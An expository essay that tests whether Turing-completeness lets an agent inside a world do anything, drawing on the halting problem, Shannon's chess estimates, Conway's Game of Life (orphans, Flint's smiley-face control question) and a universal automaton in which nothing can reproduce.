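# Does a Turing-complete world let an agent inside it do anything?

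## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A system is Turing-complete, or universal, if, given unlimited memory and time, it can simulate any Turing machine and so run any program. A Turing machine is a simple imaginary computer that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. Nearly all programming languages are Turing-complete. Some things that nobody built as computers are also Turing-complete, including the card game Magic: The Gathering and some grids of cells that change by a fixed rule.

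Some writers reason that if a world can run any program, nothing limits the complexity of what can arise there or the abilities of an agent inside it. This view is current. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has called brains and AI models approximate Turing machines, and some work on coding agents that rewrite their own programs relies on a similar idea. Evaluating this reasoning requires a little theory of computation, most of it from the 1930s.

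### Turing machines and universal machines

A Turing machine has a control unit, which is always in one of a finite number of states, and a tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol from a finite alphabet. At each step the machine reads one square. Its state and the contents of the square determine which symbol it writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next. The table of rules for these steps is the machine's program.

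The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a machine with two states. In the first state it writes 0, moves right and switches to the second, where it writes 1, moves right and switches back. Started on a blank tape, it writes 0101 and so on without end. Another machine adds two numbers. To add 3 and 4, it starts with four strokes for 3 and five for 4, separated by a gap. It erases the first stroke, fills the gap with a stroke and erases one more, leaving eight strokes, which represent 7.

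The machine's tape is unbounded, meaning that the machine has used only finitely many squares at any moment, but there is no fixed limit on how many it may use later. Time is unbounded in the same way. A function is computable if some program gives the right answer for every input after finitely many steps, however many that may be. Turing deliberately left limits on memory and time out of this definition, so that no function would count as uncomputable merely for lack of memory or time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some computable functions may therefore need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe.

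Each machine so far does one job. Turing saw that a table of rules is itself text, which another machine can read. A universal Turing machine keeps two things on its tape: the rules of some other machine, and a record of that machine's current state, position and tape. It finds the rule that matches the recorded state and symbol, updates the record by one step, and repeats. Its own rules stay the same, so to give it a different job, someone writes a different description on the tape. Yurii Rogozhin found a universal machine with only four states, six symbols and 22 rules.

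A mathematician can prove that a new system is Turing-complete by showing that it can imitate a system already known to be Turing-complete. Many of the best-known proofs concern cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update together by one rule, with each cell's next state depending only on nearby cells. In Rule 110, one of the simplest Turing-complete examples, the grid is a single row, each cell is on or off, and a cell's next state depends only on its own current state and those of its two neighbours.

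The claim that universal systems allow unlimited complexity also needs a measure of complexity. One such measure is algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of symbols. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a record of two million coin tosses almost certainly can't be produced by a program much shorter than the record itself.

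### The Church–Turing thesis

The Church–Turing thesis is the usual reason for treating a strip of tape and a table of rules as a model of computation in general. Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church put it forward independently in the mid-1930s. According to the thesis, a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines a method as effective if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, produces its result in finitely many steps, and could in principle be followed by a person with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity.

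Nobody can prove the thesis in the ordinary way, because the idea of an effective method is informal, but the evidence for it is good. Church, Turing, Emil Post and others defined computability in quite different terms, and all their definitions turned out to pick out the same functions. No one has produced a plainly effective method that no Turing machine can follow. The logician Georg Kreisel objected that the definitions could agree and still share an error. A partial precedent is the primitive recursive functions, which might have passed for all the calculable functions until 1928, when Wilhelm Ackermann described a calculable function that is not primitive recursive. Turing's own argument avoids this worry because it derives the machine from the limits of a human clerk, who can take in only so many symbols at a glance and has only finitely many states of mind.

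The Church-Turing thesis concerns only what a person working by rote can calculate. The claims that every physical process is computable and that a mind is a computer go further and need their own support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that some statements now called the Church-Turing thesis are "at best very distant relatives" of what Church and Turing proposed.

### What no program can do

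A universal machine has a capability ceiling, which is a limit on the tasks it can perform even with unlimited memory and time. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine, given a program's text and an input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. The problem is undecidable, which means that no single program answers every instance correctly.

Suppose there were such a program, H, which always finishes and correctly reports whether any given program "stops" or "runs forever" on any given input. We could then write a second program, D, which takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If H reports "stops", D loops forever. If H reports "runs forever", D stops. Now suppose D is given its own text. If D stops, H must have reported "runs forever", and if D runs forever, H must have reported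 "stops". H is wrong in both cases. Since D needs only H and a loop, we could write D if H existed, so H cannot exist.

The result rules out a method that works for every program, but some programs can still be settled individually. A program consisting of the single instruction "repeat forever" clearly will not stop, and software tools have proved that certain routines in Windows device drivers always finish. A universal system can run D, or any other program, but an agent inside that system may have no general way to learn the outcome except to wait, and no way to know how long to wait.

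Strictly speaking, no physical computer is universal, because its memory is finite. A laptop has a finite number of possible configurations, so without outside input it must eventually halt or return to an earlier configuration and then repeat the same loop forever. The halting problem for any one physical computer is therefore decidable by running it until it halts or repeats a configuration. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky cautioned against making much of this. A machine with a million two-state parts has 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> configurations, a number about 300,000 digits long, and no one could wait for it to complete such a cycle. For most purposes it is more useful to treat the laptop as an approximation to a universal machine. It does what the ideal machine would do for every program that fits in its memory, and adding memory extends that range. The approximation fails for programs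 that need more memory than the laptop has, and a claim about "any program" includes those.

### The argument step by step

With these ideas in place, the inference from Turing-completeness to an agent without limits looks like this:

1. The system is Turing-complete, so it can run any program.
2. For any computable behaviour, some program produces it.
3. So any computable behaviour is possible in the system.
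4. So an agent inside the system can come to show that behaviour.

The first two steps are true by definition. They establish that the system can express every computation, given unlimited memory and time. The word "computable" in step 2 excludes a general solution to the halting problem.

Step 3 is sound if "behaviour" means a computation. But an agent's behaviour usually means acting on its surroundings, such as by moving an object, building a copy of itself or fending off a rival. A Turing machine's result is a row of symbols, and a world might let its inhabitants compute the plan of a wall without giving them any means of laying a brick. Computer scientists have argued for decades over whether Turing's model adequately describes programs that exchange messages with an environment as they run. Yuri Gurevich, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that Turing machines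 can simulate a wide class of interactive algorithms as far as their inputs and outputs go. Even if he is right, an output's effect outside the program depends on the laws of the surrounding world, and a proof of universality need not cover that effect.

In step 3, "possible" means possible with unlimited memory and time, and an agent has neither. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that differences in the time and memory needed are often so vast that they amount to differences in kind, like the one between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. Complexity theorists look at how the number of steps grows with the size *n* of the problem. For *n* = 100, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000 of them and a method that takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps needs about 10<sup>30</sup>, though both count as computable.

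Step 4 is the weak one because it raises the question of whether an agent can find the behaviour by its own search or learning. Universality guarantees that the right program exists and that the system could run it. But the agent is one particular arrangement with one particular starting state, and universality doesn't imply that this arrangement will ever turn into the one that runs the right program. A universal Turing machine does nothing useful with a blank tape. Someone has to write the program's description on it, and in steps 1 to 3 the mathematician does this from outside the system.

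A defender of the argument could reply that the agent can eventually find the program it needs by trying every program. It would list all programs in order of length and run them in rotation, a few steps at a time, so that no endless loop holds up the rest. This works only if the agent starts out with this search procedure and a test for success, nothing disturbs it while it searches, and failed trials do it no lasting harm. Even then, the search can take a very long time, since there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> strings of *n* binary digits to try.

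Kurt Gödel described a clear case of the same difficulty in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Aaronson discusses. No program can determine, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. The question becomes decidable if it is restricted to proofs of at most *n* symbols, because a computer can check every string up to that length. But if *n* is 1,000, the stars would die long before the computer got through all 2<sup>1000</sup> candidates. Gödel added that it is far from obvious how to rule out a much faster method. The time a blind search takes is therefore only an upper limit on the time an agent needs to find something, and a cleverer searcher may do far better. How much better depends on the searcher and the problem, not on the universality of the system they share.

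So the last step needs further premises. The agent's computations must be able to affect its surroundings in the relevant way, its search or learning must lead from where it starts to the behaviour, and it must have enough memory, time and data both to find the behaviour and to perform it. A behaviour is practically reachable when an agent can arrive at it by its own search or learning with the resources it has. Universality doesn't guarantee any of these premises. They may still hold in particular cases, so each universal system must be examined separately.

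### Perfect chess

Chess illustrates the difference between what is computable and what is practically reachable. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) observed that every game must end, because fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move make a draw. A machine could therefore follow every line of play to its finish, mark each finish as a win, a loss or a draw, and work backwards. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. Applying this procedure all the way back to the opening position gives perfect play, and any Turing-complete system can express it.

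Shannon then estimated the size of the job. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by White and one by Black give roughly 1,000 possibilities. A typical game lasts about 40 such pairs of moves, so there are about 1,000<sup>40</sup>, or 10<sup>120</sup>, lines of play. At one line per microsecond, a machine would need "over 10<sup>90</sup> years" to choose its first move. The division actually gives about 10<sup>106</sup> years. A machine could instead look up the best move in a dictionary of all positions, but the dictionary would need around 10<sup>43</sup> entries.

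These figures apply to particular methods, and a game can have a shortcut. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, a player can write the size of each pile in binary and count the ones in each column. If all the counts are even, the player about to move will lose against correct play. This test makes perfect play easy, however many lines of play there are. Shannon thought chess would probably never yield such a formula, because its rules are arbitrary and complicated. Reasoning can still settle some questions without any search. If chess let a player pass, White could always get at least a draw. If White had no winning first move, White could pass, and Black would face the mirror image of the same position and have no winning move either.

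Shannon's practical proposal was to give up on perfect play and have the machine look a few moves ahead, scoring the resulting positions by rough rules, such as counting a queen as nine pawns and a rook as five. Programs built on that plan went on to beat the best human players while examining a tiny fraction of the full tree of possible moves. Both strong play and exhaustive search are computable, but only strong play proved practical. People found the rules for scoring positions. The computers could have run those programs from the start, but that ability did nothing to produce them.

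### The Turing tar-pit

Programmers use the term "Turing tar-pit" for a system in which, as the American computer scientist Alan Perlis put it in a 1982 list of epigrams, "everything is possible but nothing of interest is easy". Perlis told programmers to beware of the tar-pit but did not explain the phrase, and readers have generally taken it as a comment on how little a system needs to be universal. The University of Washington lecture slide *Tradeoff between expressiveness and performance* quotes the epigram to distinguish computability from effectiveness: one can in principle write any program in any programming language, and the interesting differences between languages lie in how well one can do it.

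An extreme case is the MOV instruction on the x86 processors found in many personal computers. It only copies data from one place to another, yet it is enough for Turing-completeness if one ignores the limit on memory. Someone could in principle write a spreadsheet or a chess program with nothing else, but even comparing two numbers would require working out what to copy where, and a programmer who knows that a solution exists still has to find it. Ordinary languages spare people this work by providing ready-made parts such as arithmetic, comparisons, lists and loops. These parts don't expand the set of functions a programmer can compute, but they make programs shorter and easier to find. Both matter to an agent that has to discover its own programs.

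## Conway's Game of Life: what can be built and controlled from inside

The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life in 1970, and Martin Gardner made it famous in *Scientific American*. It is a cellular automaton on an infinite square grid. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes alive, and a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive. Every other cell is dead at the next step. An agent in this world would have to be made of these cells and could act only through this rule. Life is Turing-complete, and enthusiasts have spent more than fifty years trying to build things in it, so it is a good test of how much Turing-completeness lets an agent do.

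### From gliders to a computer

A row of three live cells shows how the rule works. The middle cell has two live neighbours and survives. The end cells have one each and die, while the cells just above and below the middle have three each and come alive. The row becomes a column, then turns back into a row one step later. A two-by-two block never changes, because each of its cells has three live neighbours. Enthusiasts call any unchanging pattern a still life. A glider has five live cells and returns to its original shape after four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Brown, Karpovich and colleagues (2023) explain in *Conway's Game of Life is Omniperiodic* that random starting states usually go through a burst of chaotic activity and then settle into small patterns like these. Enthusiasts call this debris ash.

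Gliders can carry signals. A pattern called the Gosper glider gun emits one every 30 steps, and a stream of gliders can represent binary digits, with a glider for 1 and a gap for 0. Two gliders that meet at right angles with the right timing destroy each other. If a gun's full stream crosses a signal, each glider in the signal removes one from the stream and each gap lets one through, so the stream becomes an inverted copy of the signal, which is the NOT operation. If that inverted signal then crosses a second signal, a glider in the second signal survives only where the first signal also had a glider, which is AND. NOT and AND are enough to build any logic circuit. A stable seven-cell pattern called an eater destroys stray gliders and then recovers its shape.

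An engineer with circuits and some form of memory can build a computer. Paul Rendell presented a universal Turing machine in Life in 2011, with its tape held in two stacks, one for each side of the reading position. Life can also simulate any two-dimensional cellular automaton, including itself, with a large block of cells standing for each simulated cell.

All these machines need surroundings that don't disturb them. Salo and Törmä (2022), in *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life*, know of no way to run an unbounded computation in Life unless the rest of the grid is empty or at least does not interfere. Flint (2021), in *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, describes a Life computer that adds whole numbers and stops working if almost any one of its live cells is switched off.

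Universality also helped little in finding some small patterns. Brown and colleagues recount the search for oscillators, patterns that repeat after a fixed number of steps. In 1996 David Buckingham showed how to make an oscillator of any period from 61 upwards by sending a signal round a closed track of the right length, and a later component lowered the minimum to 43. Shorter periods needed other methods, and people had to find these oscillators one at a time, by hand or by computer search. Oscillators of the last two periods, 19 and 41, had still not been found when Rendell built the universal machine, and the search ended in July 2023.

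### Building with gliders

A universal constructor can build as well as compute. It takes a description of a pattern and builds that pattern elsewhere in the grid. This is possible because gliders serve as building material as well as signals. Some collisions between gliders leave behind a block or another still life, which another glider can move, change or remove.

The blog post *Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders* explains how a single line of gliders can build a pattern. The gliders hit an "elbow", an object that turns them into new gliders heading towards the building site. These arrive one at a time, so that each reaction can settle before the next begins. They assemble a "seed", a group of still lifes that, when triggered, releases many gliders from different directions at exactly the right moments. Those gliders collide to form the finished pattern. Some constructors can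 build copies of themselves.

Fifteen suitably placed gliders can start a process that produces any pattern gliders can build. Their positions must encode the entire design. Since each extra binary digit doubles the number of possible designs, the distances between the gliders must grow exponentially with the design's length in binary digits, and so must the building time. The grid must also be otherwise empty. In *Everything in Conway's Game of Life can be constructed from 15 gliders* (2022), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, one commenter pointed out that a single error would ruin the process.

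### Patterns that nothing can build

The title of that discussion overstates the result, because no process in Life can produce certain patterns. The rule determines each state's successor but not its predecessor. An empty grid, for instance, may have been empty one step earlier or may have held a single live cell, which then died. Many states share a successor in this way, and others have no predecessor. A finite pattern with no predecessor, called an orphan, can appear only in the starting state.

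Roger Banks showed in 1971 that Life has orphans, which are finite patterns that no earlier state can produce. Few small patterns are orphans, but a large enough random pattern almost certainly contains one, which makes it an orphan too. In 1972 Conway offered $50 for a pattern that can appear one step after the start but not two. An enthusiast known as mtve found one in 2016, and Salo and Törmä proved that for every number *n*, some pattern can appear *n* steps after the start but not *n* + 1.

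An agent that planned by working backwards from its goal would therefore have difficulty. Salo and Törmä (2023) proved in *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life* that recognising orphans, the patterns with no predecessor, is coNP-complete. A proposed predecessor can be checked quickly, but a fast method for recognising every orphan would also give fast methods for many other hard problems. For patterns that repeat forever across an infinite grid, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a predecessor exists.

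Conway suspected that even some still lifes might be impossible to build. *29-year-old Conway conjecture settled* (Goucher, 2022) reproduces a 1992 email in which he asked for a "Godlike still-life", "one that can only have existed for all time". Salo and Törmä found one in January 2022. It contains a patch of cells that every predecessor of the still life must also contain, in the same place. The same holds for each earlier step, so the patch can never appear unless it was there at the start.

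They found it with a SAT solver, a program that takes a list of yes-or-no conditions and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. Life suits this kind of program well because each cell of an unknown predecessor is either alive or dead, and each cell of the later pattern puts a condition on nine cells of the predecessor.

Salo and Törmä searched among patterns that fill the plane by repeating a small tile. They took a 70-by-70-cell piece and used the solver to find a predecessor, then further predecessors that differed from those already found. When the solver could find no more differences, they knew which cells had the same value in every predecessor. They cut the piece down to those cells and repeated the procedure until no more cells dropped out. Usually nothing was left. They first succeeded with a pattern they call *kynnös* (Finnish for tilled ground), which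 has a 6-by-6-cell tile. They trimmed the surviving patch to a rectangle of 22 by 28 cells with eight cells missing at each corner. A predecessor of this patch involves about 700 cells, so they could not have checked all 2<sup>700</sup> candidates one by one.

Adding live cells around the patch turns it into a finite still life. The first version had 374 live cells. Oscar Cunningham, another Life enthusiast, soon found one with 306, the fewest possible for that patch. Enthusiasts have since found other patches with the same property. According to LifeWiki's *Unique father problem*, the smallest known still life containing such a patch has, since April 2025, been one with 154 live cells.

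The theorem rules out every way of building the patch, with or without gliders. A computer in Life could store the patch as a table of ones and zeros and predict what it would do next, but no machine in Life could create it in the grid. A "universal" constructor is universal only in the sense that it can build any pattern that gliders can build.

The theorem applies only to the patch, because the still life's outer cells may have been different one step earlier. Salo and Törmä left open whether any still life forces all of its live cells in this way. A well-aimed glider destroys the patch, and nothing can then bring it back.

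Small still lifes are much easier to make. Gliders can build every one with up to 23 live cells. The last of these constructions was found in January 2026, as *All 23-Bit Still Lifes Are Glider Constructible* reports. Even a single tile of kynnös, with a few cells added to keep it stable, takes only 20 gliders. But those gliders have to come from all four sides through empty space, so the same method can't add a second tile next to the first. When Goucher wrote in January 2022, nobody knew whether two adjacent tiles could be built at all.

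### Flint's control question

The patch shows that even a builder with an empty grid cannot reach some targets. Alex Flint, an independent researcher, asked how much a machine could control if its surroundings were full of clutter. In his example, you choose the starting state of every cell in one 10<sup>20</sup> by 10<sup>20</sup> corner of a 10<sup>30</sup> by 10<sup>30</sup> Life grid. All the other cells start at random, and you can't see them before you choose. The goal is for the whole grid to look as much as possible like a giant smiley face after 10<sup>60</sup> steps. Flint asks whether any choice for the corner can achieve this.

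The corner makes up only one part in 10<sup>20</sup> of the grid. Time is less of a problem, at least for crossing the grid, because signals in Life can travel at up to one cell per step, and 10<sup>60</sup> steps would be enough for about 10<sup>30</sup> crossings. Flint suggests that one possible solution is to build an AI in the corner that can examine its surroundings with sensors, form hypotheses about them, and move, grow and rearrange cells.

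No starting pattern in the corner can work in every possible surrounding. Richard Kennaway, commenting on the essay, pointed out that the random cells might contain an exact copy of your pattern in the opposite corner, rotated by half a turn, with only empty cells in between. Life's rule treats all directions alike, so the grid would keep this symmetry forever and could never become a smiley face, which lacks it. The opposite corner might also contain a machine built to draw a frown. Flint therefore changed the question to require success in at least 99% of random surroundings.

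Rivals of that kind would be extremely rare. A particular pattern of *n* cells has one chance in 2<sup>*n*</sup> of appearing at any given place, so a random grid of 10<sup>60</sup> cells should contain most patterns of up to about 199 cells, roughly a 14 by 14 square. Cunningham, who made this argument in the comments, got a 20 by 20 square by assuming a grid with 10<sup>60</sup> cells on each side. Both squares are far too small to contain a machine that could compete.

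### Why the target has to be simple

The target has to be a simple picture, such as a smiley face, because most final states are impossible to reach. The corner has 10<sup>40</sup> cells, each alive or dead, so there are 2<sup>10<sup>40</sup></sup> ways to fill it. The whole grid has 10<sup>60</sup> cells and 2<sup>10<sup>60</sup></sup> possible states. Life is deterministic, so once the surroundings are fixed, each way of filling the corner leads to exactly one final state. Your choices can therefore lead to at most 2<sup>10<sup>40</sup></sup> final states, or 2<sup>10<sup>40</sup> − 10<sup>60</sup></sup> of the total. Since 10<sup>40</sup> is negligible next to 10<sup>60</sup>, this is close to one in 2<sup>10<sup>60</sup></sup>.

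The same limit applies on a grid of ten cells if you control two of them. You have four choices and there are 1,024 final states, so you can't reach at least 1,020 of them. This limit holds in any deterministic world where an agent chooses only part of the starting state, no matter how intelligent the agent is or how much time it has.

Flint asks for a close match instead of an exact one, partly because an exact target might contain an orphan. But a looser standard alone would not make most targets reachable. If one cell in every hundred may be wrong, each final state matches roughly 2<sup>0.08 × 10<sup>60</sup></sup> of the 2<sup>10<sup>60</sup></sup> possible targets, which is a vanishingly small fraction. It remains vanishingly small when multiplied by the number of ways to fill the corner.

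Flint also requires the target to have low algorithmic complexity. A typical arrangement of 10<sup>60</sup> cells has no description much shorter than a list of all its cells. The corner has no room for such a list, but instructions for drawing a smiley face fit easily. A short description doesn't guarantee that a machine can produce the target. A grid tiled with kynnös has one, but no machine could produce that grid exactly from surroundings that lacked the patch.

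### Clearing the ash

Drawing the face on an empty grid would be an ordinary engineering job for a universal constructor. In Flint's version, the random region soon settles into ash, which the machine has to clear away first. This is easier in one respect than it would be in our universe, because many different messes in Life can turn into the same empty space. Our laws of physics are reversible at the lowest level, so anyone who tidies one place must move the disorder somewhere else.

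The machine would have trouble even finding out what was in front of it. The only way to examine a distant object in Life is to send something towards it, and Cunningham warned that a probe that hits something unexpected creates more chaos to clear up. Incoming gliders are another danger, because nothing travels faster through empty space, so no signal can arrive first to warn the machine. Flint replied that we are in the same position with light and still learn from it, partly because we are so much larger than a photon. A Life machine might also have to be enormous compared with a glider.

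Enthusiasts had been experimenting with ash for years before Flint's essay. In the forum thread *Life inside the game of life*, the user itaibn reported firing gliders into ash one after another. With 200 or 1,000 steps between gliders, the stream slowly cut a narrow path, in some runs as long as 10,000 cells. With 30 or 100 steps between them, this did not seem to work. At 200 steps, extending the path by one cell along the diagonal took about 20 gliders, or 4,000 steps. A single stream at that rate could not get through a grid of 10<sup>60</sup> cells in 10<sup>60</sup> steps, so the machine would need a great many streams at once.

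The paths were also too narrow to build in. Further tests had shown by January 2015 that one promising method of widening them failed. Sometimes the stream hit an eater or a similar object, which absorbed every glider and stayed in place. Cunningham later tried twenty adjacent lanes of gliders, hoping that the collisions would destroy more ash than they made. Another commenter, who had run a similar experiment, said both experiments produced a "stalagmite of ash".

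Another idea in the thread was to test the ground before building on it. The machine would set off a small reaction beside each spot that should send a glider back only if the spot was empty. If no glider came back, the machine would go back to clearing. The Life expert Dave Greene thought a design like this would soon meet some "cleaner-proof" ash and repeat the same failed test forever, unless it could detect the failure and try a different reaction. No version could be completely reliable, because some arrangements of ash would send a glider back even though the spot wasn't empty. But if the machine copied itself, the number of machines would still grow as long as more than half of its attempts succeeded.

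Greene later commented on Flint's essay that enthusiasts had made significant progress, with the latest experiments dating from October 2021. Greene wrote that a method for clearing large regions of ash was not yet "entirely proven" but looked much more likely than it had a year earlier. Nobody had built a smiley-face machine, but Greene thought the method might be reliable enough for a very slow one to succeed more than 99% of the time, which would meet Flint's standard.

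### Does control require intelligence?

Flint also proposed that any pattern which comes to control a region much larger than itself must do so through "perception, cognition, and action that are recognizably AI-like". Several commenters disagreed. One of them, itaibn0, the enthusiast who had fired gliders into ash, argued that ash is much the same everywhere, so a method that clears one part of it should clear the rest. The designer might need great intelligence to find the method, but the machine itself could follow a fixed routine.

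Flint replied that matter in our universe is also spread fairly evenly, and yet a small device would seem to need something like AI to rearrange the cosmos. In itaibn0's view, the comparison fails because our universe is uniform only on the largest scales. On smaller scales it contains stars, planets and raindrops, and intelligence is useful because it can deal with such variety. Settled ash, by contrast, has little structure between the size of a small still life and the size of the whole grid.

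Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that an AI in Life would be as vulnerable to the random surroundings as any other machine. It could not control anything if stray gliders destroyed its computer, however clever its program. Anyone who could protect an AI from the ash could probably also build a much simpler machine that draws the face. Ngo added that trees and bacteria have transformed the Earth without being intelligent. Flint accepted these examples but grouped them with humans and future AIs, because they all start small and go on to reshape large regions. Ngo thought this stretched the term "AI" too far.

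I find itaibn0's and Ngo's objections convincing for random ash.

Random ash contains little that a machine would need to learn, and a designer who knows the rule can work out the cleaning method in advance. Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, suggested a harder version of the question, in which a fixed routine would not be enough because the surroundings contain hidden patterns or the machine has to discover the rule for itself. Kosoy also doubted that Life was the best setting and pointed to work on physical universality. A world is physically universal if any transformation of any finite region can be carried out by suitably arranging the rest of the world. Life is not, because no arrangement of the rest of the grid can turn a region into an orphan.

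## A Turing-complete automaton in which nothing can reproduce

Life can run any program, and some patterns in it can build copies of themselves. The first ability does not guarantee the second, though the two are easy to connect because the earliest self-reproducing pattern was also a universal computer.

The mathematician John von Neumann began designing that pattern in the 1940s, for a cellular automaton on a square grid with 29 possible states per cell. Estimates of its size run from 50,000 to 200,000 cells. It has a tape of instructions, a control unit that reads the tape and computes, and an arm that reaches into empty space and sets the cells there. The arm builds the pattern described on the tape, so if the tape describes the machine itself, the arm builds a second machine.

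The second machine needs a tape too, and a description that had to contain a full description of itself would never end. Von Neumann solved this by using the tape twice. The first machine follows it as instructions, then copies it symbol by symbol without interpreting it and gives the copy to the second machine. Cells also use their DNA in both ways, as Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) point out in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, but von Neumann found his solution before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

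Another reason to expect reproduction in any Turing-complete system is that every Turing-complete language has quines, which are programs that print their own text. Because Life is Turing-complete, people also believed it contained self-reproducing patterns before anyone had proved that it did.

Cotler and colleagues constructed a Turing-complete automaton in which no active pattern can multiply, which shows that universality does not guarantee reproduction. Reproduction does not require universality either. In 1984 Christopher Langton published a loop of 86 cells that copies itself but cannot run arbitrary programs.

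### What counts as hosting a computer

The proof needed an exact definition of a Turing-complete automaton, which is not straightforward because a Turing machine has an input, a moment when it halts and an output, while the cells of an automaton just keep updating. Treating the grid as a computer requires an encoder, which turns the machine's tape into a starting pattern, and a decoder, which turns later states of the grid back into a tape. The definition must limit the encoder and decoder, because otherwise they could do all the computing themselves.

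Under a careless definition, an automaton that only shifts every cell one place to the left at each step is Turing-complete. The encoder could run a universal Turing machine in advance and write its whole history along the row, one tape after another, and the decoder could read off each stage of the computation as the row slides past. An automaton that stores the input unchanged and adds a 1 to a growing line of 1s at each step would also qualify, if the decoder may count the 1s and then run the machine for that many steps.

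Cotler and colleagues therefore require the encoder and decoder to be simpler than the computation credited to the automaton. The encoder may write only a finite pattern against a simple background, such as a blank or repeating one. The encoder and decoder must both finish within a time limit that depends on how much of the simulated tape is in use. The shifting automaton fails because its encoder would have to write an endless history. The counting automaton fails because a machine can run for any number of steps on a short tape, so no time limit based on tape use would be long enough for the decoder.

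An automaton is locally universal if it can host a universal Turing machine under these conditions, in a bounded region that grows as the machine uses more tape. People usually mean this when they call a cellular automaton Turing-complete. A globally universal automaton can simulate every automaton of the same or lower dimension, across the whole infinite grid at once. Each block of cells represents one simulated cell, and neighbouring blocks represent neighbouring cells.

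A globally universal automaton is also locally universal, because one of the automata it can simulate hosts a universal Turing machine. The converse fails for reversible automata, in which every state of the grid has exactly one predecessor. Some reversible automata can host a universal computer, but none can simulate an automaton whose rule turns every cell blank in a single step.

If the simulated automaton starts in a nonblank pattern that repeats at regular intervals, its encoding in the reversible automaton also repeats. One finite block then determines the whole grid, so the grid can take only finitely many states. Since no two states lead to the same next state, the grid must eventually return to its starting state. The decoder would then produce the original pattern, even though the simulated grid should have gone blank and stayed blank.

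### Heads that cannot meet

The automaton in which nothing can reproduce is a single row of cells. Each cell holds a tape symbol and may also hold an arrow and a head, which is the moving part of a Turing machine and its current state. A row can contain many heads. A head on its own reads and writes symbols as it moves, like the head of a universal Turing machine, but it also leaves an arrow in each cell showing which way it went.

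Two further rules keep the heads apart. Heads in neighbouring cells halt permanently. A head also halts if it is about to enter a cell whose arrow points in the direction the head is moving.

The second rule lets a head revisit its own cells but not those of another head. Suppose a head is about to move left. If it has been in the next cell before, it must have exited that cell by moving right, so the arrow there points right and the head may enter. If the arrow points left, either another head made it or it was there from the start.

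If the row begins with one head and no arrows, neither rule ever applies. The head can run any program, so the automaton is locally universal. Cotler and colleagues call it the "non-talking heads" automaton because heads in the same row cannot exchange information.

With several heads, no head can reach the cell where one of its neighbours started. If a head travels left towards its neighbour's starting cell and the neighbour is still there, the two end up side by side and halt. If the neighbour has gone, it must have gone left, since otherwise the two would already have met. It left behind an arrow pointing left, and the approaching head halts when it meets that arrow. The same argument applies to a head travelling right.

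A proof that nothing reproduces also needs a test for reproduction. The test must exclude cases like red dye spreading through water, which makes more and more red water but isn't an organism. Cotler and colleagues require a pattern that passes through at least two different states. Its copies must do the same, and their number must grow without limit. Rotated and reflected copies count, and individual copies may die. The starting state must be simple outside a finite region, which rules out starting with an endless supply of organisms. Langton's loop and von Neumann's machine both meet this minimum standard.

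No pattern can reproduce in the non-talking heads automaton. Cells change only where a head is working, and the rules never add a head, so a finite number of heads can keep only a finite number of patterns active. A repeating background might contain infinitely many heads, but a pattern placed in it could at most make the nearest ones halt, without affecting the rest.

The formula in the paper does not quite match the paper's description of the rules. Read literally, the formula puts a halted head in the empty cell behind every moving head. The proof relies on the rules as described, and a corrected formula could implement them if each cell's update depended on cells up to two away instead of one.

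A head in this automaton could still write copies of its own program on blank tape, as a quine does. But the copies would be inert text, because there would be no second head to run them. Cotler and colleagues compare this to an organism that can read its DNA and make proteins but cannot reproduce. An agent in such a world could compute anything a Turing machine can, including a full description of itself, but it could never reproduce.

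### Life, Rule 110 and the stronger kind of universality

This automaton is arguably artificial, since its inventors chose the rules to keep the heads apart. A single counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every universal system, but we may learn little from it about the systems people study. Cotler and colleagues say that most natural examples are both locally and globally universal. Bruno Durand and Zsuzsanna Róka showed in 1999 that Life is one of them.

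According to Cotler and colleagues, every globally universal automaton supports universal self-reproducers, which are patterns that can both copy themselves and run any program. Every automaton that supports such patterns is in turn locally universal. Neither statement holds in reverse. The non-talking heads automaton is locally universal but supports no self-reproducer. A three-dimensional reversible automaton can simulate von Neumann's automaton, including its self-reproducing machine, but no reversible automaton is globally universal.

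The link from global universality to reproduction depends partly on a choice of definition. Nobody has a complete formal definition of universal self-reproduction, so Cotler and colleagues stipulate that an automaton supports it if it can simulate another automaton that does. This is reasonable, but it allows a lot of preparation. If Life simulated von Neumann's automaton, even the empty space around the machine would consist of working blocks of Life cells, and someone would have to fill the infinite grid with these blocks before the first copy could appear. The self-copying constructors that Life enthusiasts have designed can work in an empty grid, which the theorem does not guarantee.

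The objection holds for Life, but it relies on a property that someone has to prove separately for each automaton. Nobody has proved it for Rule 110, a Turing-complete automaton with a single row of on-off cells.

Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal by making it simulate a cyclic tag system, which has a string of Ys and Ns and a fixed list of words that it cycles through. At each step, the system deletes the first symbol of the string, adds the current word to the end if that symbol was Y, and moves on to the next word. Some cyclic tag systems can simulate a universal Turing machine. In Rule 110, small moving patterns represent the symbols and words. The words keep arriving from the right, so the computer needs an endless repeating pattern to supply them.

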